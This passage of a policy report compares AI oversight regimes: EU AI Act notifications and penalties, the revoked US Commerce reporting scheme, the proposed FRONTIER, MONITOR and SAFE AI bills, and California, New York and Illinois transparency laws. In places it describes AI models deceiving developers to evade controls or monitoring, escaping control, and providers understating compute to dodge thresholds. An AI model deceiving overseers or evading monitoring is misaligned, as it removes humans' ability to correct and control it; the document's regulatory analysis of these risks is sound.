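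These limits apply to any breach of the general-purpose model rules, and the Act has no separate scale for late notices. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a breach, so a notice filed three days late is unlikely to attract a fine near the maximum. Implementing the Code of Practice can reduce a fine. The guidelines say that the Commission will use fines against providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A company that should have notified the Commission in August 2025 and still hadn't a year later could therefore be fined, while one that filed late but within that year probably would not be.

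Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. The Commission also adopted detailed procedural rules on 20 July 2026 that explain how it can evaluate models, including through the interfaces that developers use to connect software to them, according to a summary by the law firm Sorainen.

The strongest measure is removing a model from the EU market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised that possibility on 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving AI agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". A missing notice alone would hardly be an extreme case, but it could leave the Commission unaware of a model until an incident occurred. The provider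 would then face questions about both the incident and the missing notice.

### What is known about notifications

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public. No provider is known to have contested its classification or been fined for failing to notify, and the Commission is not known to have designated any model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every provider has filed on time.

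The list would not have to reveal much. A model's name and provider are seldom trade secrets once the model is on sale. A notice about an unannounced model might be one, but the Commission could leave that model off the list until its release.

The AI Office's first information requests, from August 2026, included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU. The Office must therefore have a working list of those providers, compiled either from notices or from its own research. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) also refers to dozens of companies. The Commission has not published their names, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner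 responsible for technology, did not identify them when she confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests also covered copyright, which concerns every general-purpose model, so the number of recipients is weak evidence of how many models are above 10^25 FLOP.

### The problem of self-declared compute

The Commission usually learns a model's training compute from the company that trained it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute (Uuk,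 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The risk that a provider understates its compute is most serious near the threshold, where the permitted error can hide a crossing. If a run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, a provider that assumed 32 per cent would calculate 9.6 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold, and would not notify the Commission. An outsider would struggle to prove bad faith. A provider could also undercount the compute used to generate synthetic data, because only the provider knows how much text it generated and discarded.

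Understating a frontier run would be much harder. To bring a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP below the threshold, the provider would have to claim that it used about 3,300 chips instead of 100,000 for the 87 days. Cloud contracts, chip orders and electricity use would contradict the claim. A provider that had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter would also gain little from understating the total, since it would already have publicly committed to the chapter's systemic-risk measures.

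The Commission can check a declaration by requesting the records behind an estimate, and the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. It can also use the description of the method in each notice to test, for example, whether the stated number of chips could have produced the stated total compute in the time available. Companies that have not signed the Code can expect more information requests. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which lets people who work with a provider report violations anonymously. A former engineer, for example, may know far more about a run's true size than any outside analyst.

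If the compute figure remains in dispute, the Commission can test the model and designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities, but the duties would start only at designation. Testing also can't establish how much compute the provider used, because developers can reach similar capabilities with very different amounts. The Commission would still need the provider's training records to prove that the provider should have notified it.

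Whether the Commission uses these powers often enough will depend partly on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine the records of a few large runs, but it is not enough to audit the training of every model near 10^25 FLOP while also testing the most capable ones.

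Whether a provider gave notice on time is even harder to check than how much compute it used. The Commission could use chip logs to find out when a run passed 10^25 FLOP, but not when the provider first expected it to. For the expected date, it would need budgets, contracts and internal plans, and it would have to know about the model before it could ask for them.

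## Reports to the US Commerce Department: the lapsed scheme and its proposed successors

No US federal law currently requires a developer to tell the government that a training run has crossed, or will cross, a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created such a duty in October 2023, and the Commerce Department started collecting answers in January 2024. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Members of Congress have since drafted several replacements, but none had become law by early December 2026.

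### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

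The order also set compute thresholds that companies could apply before training. Until Commerce chose different ones, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to tell the department who owned and held a model's weights, how they secured those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The order required companies to report the results of any such tests, but not to run them.

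The order gave Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports. According to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. The bureau has not published the answers, which are confidential by law, and does not appear to have named the recipients. The survey is the only known round of reporting under the order.

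### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

The rule the bureau proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to come forward themselves, whereas for the survey the bureau had to find them. Any "covered US person" would have had to e-mail the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The term meant American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. A foreign company training abroad would not have had to report, but its American subsidiary would have if the subsidiary did the training.

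The notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have covered the previous quarter and the activities planned for the next six months. In the proposal's introduction, the six months run from the end of the quarter, but in the text of the rule they run from the notification, so a filing due on 15 April would have included plans up to 15 October.

Fixed dates are easy for companies to plan around, but the government can wait a long time to learn about a run. The table uses the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which takes 87 days to reach 3 × 10^26 operations.

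| Company decides on the run | Training starts | First notification due | Timing relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 16 April | 15 April | 1 day before the start |
| 16 April | 16 April | 15 July | 3 days after the end |
| 16 April | 1 October | 15 July | 78 days before the start |
| 16 April | 1 February | 15 October | 109 days before the start |

A company that decided on 16 April would have had 90 days to report. If it started at once, it would have passed 10^26 operations on 15 May and finished training on 12 July, before the bureau had heard of the run. Under the EU rules, a provider that first estimated its compute on 16 April would have to notify the European Commission by 30 April. The quarterly system would have worked better for runs planned well in advance, and in 2024 the bureau could reasonably have expected most runs of this size to be. A company with a large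 cluster already running can now decide on a run and finish it between two filing dates.

The notification would have been brief. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days from the bureau's notice to correct an incomplete notification or answer. It would have had seven days to answer any requests for clarification, though it could have asked for more time.

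The rule set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions. Even if the bureau had sent them on 15 July, the company in the second row would not have owed answers until 14 August, 33 days after training ended, and it could have released the model by then. The answers would have contained much more information than an EU notification.

A company whose large runs had ended would still have had to affirm to the bureau, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report. If its last notification was on 15 July 2025, the affirmations would have continued until 15 April 2027. The requirement would have taken companies very little effort, and it would have prevented them from simply stopping their reports. A company that resumed large-scale training without telling the bureau would have had to send a false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a failure to report.

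### Which runs counted

The proposed trigger was a single training run above 10^26 operations. The three state laws add later training to the original run, but the bureau's text didn't clearly do so. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but didn't specify when one run ended and another began. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning six months later, its model would be above the state threshold, but the developer could have told the bureau that it had carried out two runs, both too small to report.

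The trigger covered "any AI model", whatever its abilities. A company would therefore have had to notify the bureau of a large run even if it expected the model to be harmless, though it could have argued in its answers that the model did not meet the order's definition. This is simpler than the EU's system, where a provider can contest the classification in its notification. But as training costs fell, the bureau could have received reports on many ordinary models. The order allowed for that by letting Commerce update the technical conditions.

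In 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all of them, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That is two months of one employee's time, which is little work for a company able to pay for a run above 10^26 operations. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models, which had a lower threshold.

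### Reports on computing clusters

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. This applied to cloud companies that rent out chips but never train a model themselves. The EU notification and the state laws have no equivalent.

The proposed rule counted a cluster as large if its machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The order's interim definition had used a network speed of 100 gigabits per second and covered only machines in a single data centre. The bureau dropped the single-data-centre condition, which suggests that it wanted to include clusters spread over several buildings.

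The cluster in the example has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so it is exactly at this threshold and one more chip would put it over. The threshold is based on theoretical maximum speed, so it does not matter that the chips run at only 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The rule excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros, but it did not specify a number format. An operator that used the eight-bit speed, which is about twice as high, would have reached the threshold with roughly 50,000 chips.

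A cluster report would have helped the bureau check what companies told it about training. If a cloud company reported a new cluster of 120,000 chips and none of its customers reported a large run, the bureau would have known whom to ask. The check would have been weaker for smaller clusters. A developer with 50,000 of the same chips can pass 10^26 operations in 58 days, but that cluster, measured at its sixteen-bit speed, would have been only half the reportable size.

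### Objections to the Commerce scheme

The scheme's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct and survey industry in support of national defence. Critics in industry and Congress objected that the Act was written to secure military supplies and that the government was using it beyond that purpose to supervise commercial software. The bureau replied that weapons makers, intelligence contractors and cybersecurity firms increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know which models exist, how reliable they are and how well their developers protect them. It also cited the Act's text, which allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and to study the capabilities of the industrial base.

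That text is broad, and the bureau has long used it to survey other industries, so a one-off survey of AI companies was fairly easy to defend legally. It was harder to defend an open-ended duty to report every quarter on the safety of products that the military might never buy. That became harder still in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. No court is known to have ruled on the question before the order ended.

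The bureau asked for comments on the frequency of the reports. Training plans change often, so a company might have had to report runs that it later cancelled or resized. Annual reports would have avoided much of that work but made the delays in the table far longer. A deadline tied to each run, like the EU's two weeks, would have given the government earlier notice and spared companies the filings between runs.

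Confidentiality was probably the more serious concern for companies. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from disclosing survey answers unless the President decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence, but hackers could still steal them. One agency would have held the locations of the largest clusters and details of the measures protecting model weights, which would be useful to anyone planning a theft. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it.

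Developers who failed to answer also risked criminal penalties. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully fails to provide required information can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is small for a large developer, but the risk of prison would probably concern its executives.

### What the revocation ended

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, just over three months before Trump revoked the order. The bureau had not issued a final rule by then and is not known to have issued one since. No company ever had to file a quarterly notification, and the companies that answered the 2024 survey have no duty to update their answers.

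The power to run surveys came from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order, and Trump's revocation affected neither. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a president could order a new survey of AI developers without new legislation. The main reason for preferring a statute is that the next president could cancel such a survey just as easily.

### Voluntary access since June 2026

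The Trump administration moved partly back towards federal oversight with an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to let the government assess certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The assessment comes before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, selected organisations that receive it before the public. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

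The order covers models based on their score on a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, rather than a compute threshold. The benchmark can catch small, dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss, but the government learns about a model only once someone can test it. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September, a full 30-day assessment would start on 2 August, three weeks after training ended in the earlier example. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders also can't work out which models should have gone through the process.

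Companies may find the request harder to refuse than the order suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a proposed licensing system, which would require developers to get approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company can decline without breaking the order, but it might be wary of how the administration would respond.

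In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a report to the government on training, so the accord does little to replace the Commerce scheme.

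### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

A detailed congressional proposal, the House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), followed in early June, within days of Trump's order. Its named sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that the draft came out of months of negotiation and that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated Trahan. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

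On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls seven weeks from draft to introduction fast for Congress on any subject.

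The July text, published by the US House of Representatives, uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and divides developers into three tiers. Every company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The higher tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
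|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must pass both tests to move up a tier. Under the spending test, a young, well-funded lab can count as large much sooner than it would under the states' test of $500 million in annual revenue. Still, a lab that had raised several billion dollars but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent on training.

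The bill would create a new post in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to write the detailed rules and receive most of the reports. The Under Secretary would have to consider raising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

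### What developers would file, and when

The July bill uses the 10^26 threshold to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to tell the government when a run crosses it. The main duties are listed below. For those marked with an asterisk, the first deadline is the later of the date shown and one year after enactment.

| Duty | Developers covered | Deadline | Who receives the information |
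|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All | At or before deployment | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All | 72 hours, with a separate 24-hour duty for imminent danger | Commerce; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases |
| Frontier AI framework | Large | 90 days after first qualifying* | The public |
| Disclosure statement | Large | 90 days after first qualifying*, then yearly | Commerce, which publishes a list of filers |
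| Hiring an independent compliance auditor | Large | 90 days after first qualifying*, then yearly | The public sees a summary and a redacted report |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Commerce |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large | At least every six months | Commerce and the developer; the public sees a redacted version |

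The 90 days matter most for a company carrying out its first large run. If the bill became law in March 2027 and a lab with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending started its first frontier run on 1 June 2028, the lab would qualify as a large frontier developer that day. Its framework and disclosure statement would be due on 30 August. On the example cluster, the run would end on 27 August. The lab could therefore finish training the model, though probably not release it, before it had to publish anything about how it managed catastrophic risk.

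A slower run would still be in progress on 30 August, and from then on the lab would need a current disclosure statement to keep developing the model. The statement would contain mostly administrative information: the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It would not include the location of the company's chips or the size of its run. Commerce could not use this provision to refuse a company because of its safety record. A company operating without a statement would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

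The framework would have to explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, secures model weights and decides whether to use or release a model. Developers would have to comply with their frameworks, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. The published transparency reports would describe each model's intended uses and risk assessments but would not have to include training compute, so Commerce would have to estimate that figure or ask the developer for it.

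Developers could redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they would have to explain the redactions and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Under the section on compliance audits, however, officials would get the redacted audit report and, on request, access to a version "redacted consistent with" the same rules. It is therefore unclear whether the Under Secretary could read a full audit report.

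The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for most breaches of these duties, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general who opted in could receive confidential reports and could also sue. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples.

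### Outside checks on the largest developers

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depended on the result. Such an audit can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but a developer with a weak framework could easily pass.

Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Safeguards would meet the bill's standard if they reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might speed up drug discovery could pass despite a substantial chance of helping someone make a weapon. The bill doesn't explain how to compare the two, which makes the verifier's judgement very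 hard. The Under Secretary's licensing rules would presumably have to provide a method.

If a verifier delivered its assessment report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the verifier what corrections it planned. The verifier would then have up to seven days to give an opinion on them. By 31 March, the developer would have to report to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the assessment with a redacted copy. If new information later invalidated a favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplementary report.

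These duties would begin later than the rest. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to do the work. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so a slow start at Commerce or a shortage of qualified applicants could delay the whole system.

### Incident reports and emergency orders

Four kinds of event would count as critical safety incidents under the July bill:

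- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so a developer would not have to report every successful red-team exercise.

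A developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If someone stole model weights on 1 May and the developer found convincing evidence at noon on 20 May, the report would be due at noon on 23 May. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

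Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting channel. Developers would have to use it for the 72-hour reports, but the bill gives no separate start date for that duty, so in practice it could not begin until the channel existed. Members of the public could also use the channel. From January 2028, Congress and the President would receive an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents.

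The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

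Officials could use this power to act on the quarterly risk summaries and incident reports, so these documents would matter more than anything companies sent to Commerce under Biden's order. The bill would also make this power the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would leave an administration less free to pressure developers informally.

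### The bills at the end of 2026

The July bill made little visible progress after its introduction. In late August, one of its sponsors, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

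Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It keeps the independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The override was probably the part of the July bill that mattered most to Obernolte, who had tried for months to find a Democrat to support one. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

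Two stricter proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

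The SAFE draft would also let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly a developer's models gained new capabilities, or how many resources went into building them. The resource limits could cover training compute, in which case officials would need to know a developer's plans before a run began. The 2024 rule would have required developers to report those plans. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

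Other members of Congress have proposed narrower duties. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 25 June bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their frontier models.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three late-2026 proposals with a Republican sponsor, is still a draft and has not been formally introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. A bill that passed would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

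## Published frameworks and release reports in three US states

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It does not have to tell the state when a run crosses that threshold, and most of its duties are to publish information on its own website. SB 53 requires two main documents: a frontier AI framework, which covers all of a large developer's frontier models, and a transparency report on each model, due by the day the model is released. New York and Illinois have adopted both requirements with some changes.

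### When each document is due

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue starts its first frontier run on 1 March 2027. It uses the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples and plans to stop at 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Date | Event | What California requires the company to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training starts | Frontier AI framework |
| 30 March | Total passes 10^26 | Nothing new |
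| 27 May | Training ends | Nothing new |
| 1 June | Staff start using the model | Nothing new |
| 1 July | Outside evaluators get access | Nothing new |
| 1 September | Customers get access | Transparency report |

Under SB 53, a company's first framework is due as soon as it qualifies as a large frontier developer. The company could argue that the framework is due on 30 March instead, because on a literal reading it has no frontier model until the model's total training compute passes 10^26 operations. If it already had a framework from an earlier model, it would not have to publish anything until September. If it planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have had to notify the European Commission no later than 14 March under EU rules.

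The transparency report requirement applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Releasing the model's weights or selling access to it counts as deployment, but sharing it mainly so that someone else can help develop or evaluate it does not. Early-access programmes are harder to classify, because customers use the model for their own work while the developer learns from their feedback. A developer that called such a programme an evaluation would have to show that evaluation was its primary purpose.

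A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is. The public would have to rely on the framework's general account of how the company handles internal use, while the state receives confidential summaries.

### What a framework must contain

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer approaches:

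1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
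6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

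The list covers most of what a safety team does, but SB 53 leaves the substance to the developer. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk, name a test that every model must pass or require any particular safeguard. The fifth item may not even require outside assessors, since a company could argue that it complies by explaining that it relies on its own staff.

"Catastrophic risk" is also narrower than it sounds. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. If a criminal used a model to plan and direct a hack that caused $2 billion in damage, but supervised the model throughout, the harm would probably fall outside the definition, and a framework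 could leave out that kind of misuse. The definition also excludes information already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

The strongest part of the duty is the requirement to "implement" and "comply with" the framework. A company that ignores its own safety policy now risks a penalty in California, whereas before 2026 it risked bad publicity. An outsider can therefore compare a company's conduct with its published promises and ask the attorney general to act on any difference.

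This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing every model for 30 days before release breaks its framework if it tests one for 20, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company committed only to "appropriate testing".

### Changing a framework

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but need only update them "as appropriate". If a developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so a developer may weaken its framework as long as it discloses the change.

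The 30 days allow a developer to release a model under a changed framework before publishing the change. For example, a developer could drop a safety test from its framework on 1 March, release a model without that test on 10 March, and publish the new framework on 31 March. For three weeks, anyone checking the release would compare it with a framework that no longer applied. The transparency report reduces the problem, because on 10 March the developer would have to summarise the assessments it had carried out under its framework, but the report doesn't have to list dropped tests.

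SB 53 doesn't define a "material" modification. Removing a risk threshold is clearly material, unlike correcting a job title. A new interpretation of an existing sentence is harder to classify, and OpenAI's first dispute under the law was about such an interpretation.

### What goes in a transparency report

The contents depend on the size of the developer:

| Information | Frontier developers below the revenue test | Large frontier developers |
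|---|---|---|
| Developer's website and a way for people to contact it | Yes | Yes |
| Release date | Yes | Yes |
| Languages and types of output | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Summary of the results | No | Yes |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
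| Other steps taken to fulfil the framework | No | Yes |

A lab with $400 million in revenue could release the most capable model in the world and publish only the information in the first five rows. That information would fit on half a page, and the lab would not have to discuss whether the model is dangerous. SB 53 would still prohibit the lab, like every frontier developer, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

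Large developers have to provide more useful information, but only in summary. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail. A developer might satisfy it with a paragraph explaining that it tested a model for weapons-related and cyber abilities, that the model stayed below its thresholds, and that one outside group took part. The law encourages developers to go further but doesn't require it.

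Neither tier of developer has to disclose training compute. Readers of a transparency report therefore can't tell whether a model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, or by how much. If a developer publishes no report, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken the law or released a model below the threshold.

A developer may include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, which is a report that AI companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. Companies that already publish system cards can comply by checking that the card includes each required item. This saves work, but readers may have to search a long document for the few passages that the law requires.

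A "substantially modified" version of a model needs its own report. SB 53 lets each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, but the developer must explain in its framework how it decides. One company might use the amount of extra training, and another the change in scores on risk tests. If a company compares each update only with the previous one, a series of small updates could add up to a large change without requiring a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so readers may not know how they decide.

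### Redactions and misleading statements

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, they might remove the questions they used to test whether a model could help make a pathogen. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting.

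The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary. SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted text for five years but, unlike the proposed FRONTIER Act, doesn't require it to send officials a copy. To get one, the attorney general would probably have to demand it in an investigation.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer with a classified defence contract might therefore be able to omit information from its published documents if the contract requires that information to be kept secret.

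Large frontier developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks in any statement, including a blog post or an interview. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence applies only to statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its framework and skips a required safeguard has still failed to comply with the framework.

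### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects, and its transparency report is mostly identical. New York's governor signed a different version on 19 December 2025, then negotiated the replacement that became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

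| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how the developer "handles" them | Same as California |
| Transparency reports due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Format of risk summaries | Any | Any | Machine-readable |
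| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York's wording should make vague frameworks harder to defend. A sentence promising "industry-standard access controls" for model weights might be enough in California, but New York's attorney general could object that it doesn't explain in detail who has access or how the company checks. No court has yet interpreted either phrase, so the practical difference is uncertain. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but California's legislators removed those words.

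New York can also expand its requirements without a new statute. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the Act and may consider further rules on reporting and publication. The Act's examples include requiring developers to provide information about the aftermath of critical safety incidents and to send their frameworks to the office. The Act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

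In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework starts a year after the duty to publish transparency reports. The Act sets a separate start date for frameworks but not for reports, so the reporting duty begins when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. During that first year, a large developer's reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Most developers will presumably use the framework they have published for California.

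Illinois requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, so that people can more easily verify developers' claims. The Act doesn't specify a format. With structured data, a researcher could write a program to compare every model's thresholds and scores, but the comparison would still take a lot of manual work if each developer invented its own format.

Law firms disagree about how well the state laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard for transparency. DLA Piper's description fits the published documents better. A company could write one framework with the detail New York expects, add machine-readable summaries to its system cards, and use the same documents in all three states, with the audit as the main exception.

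### The Illinois audit

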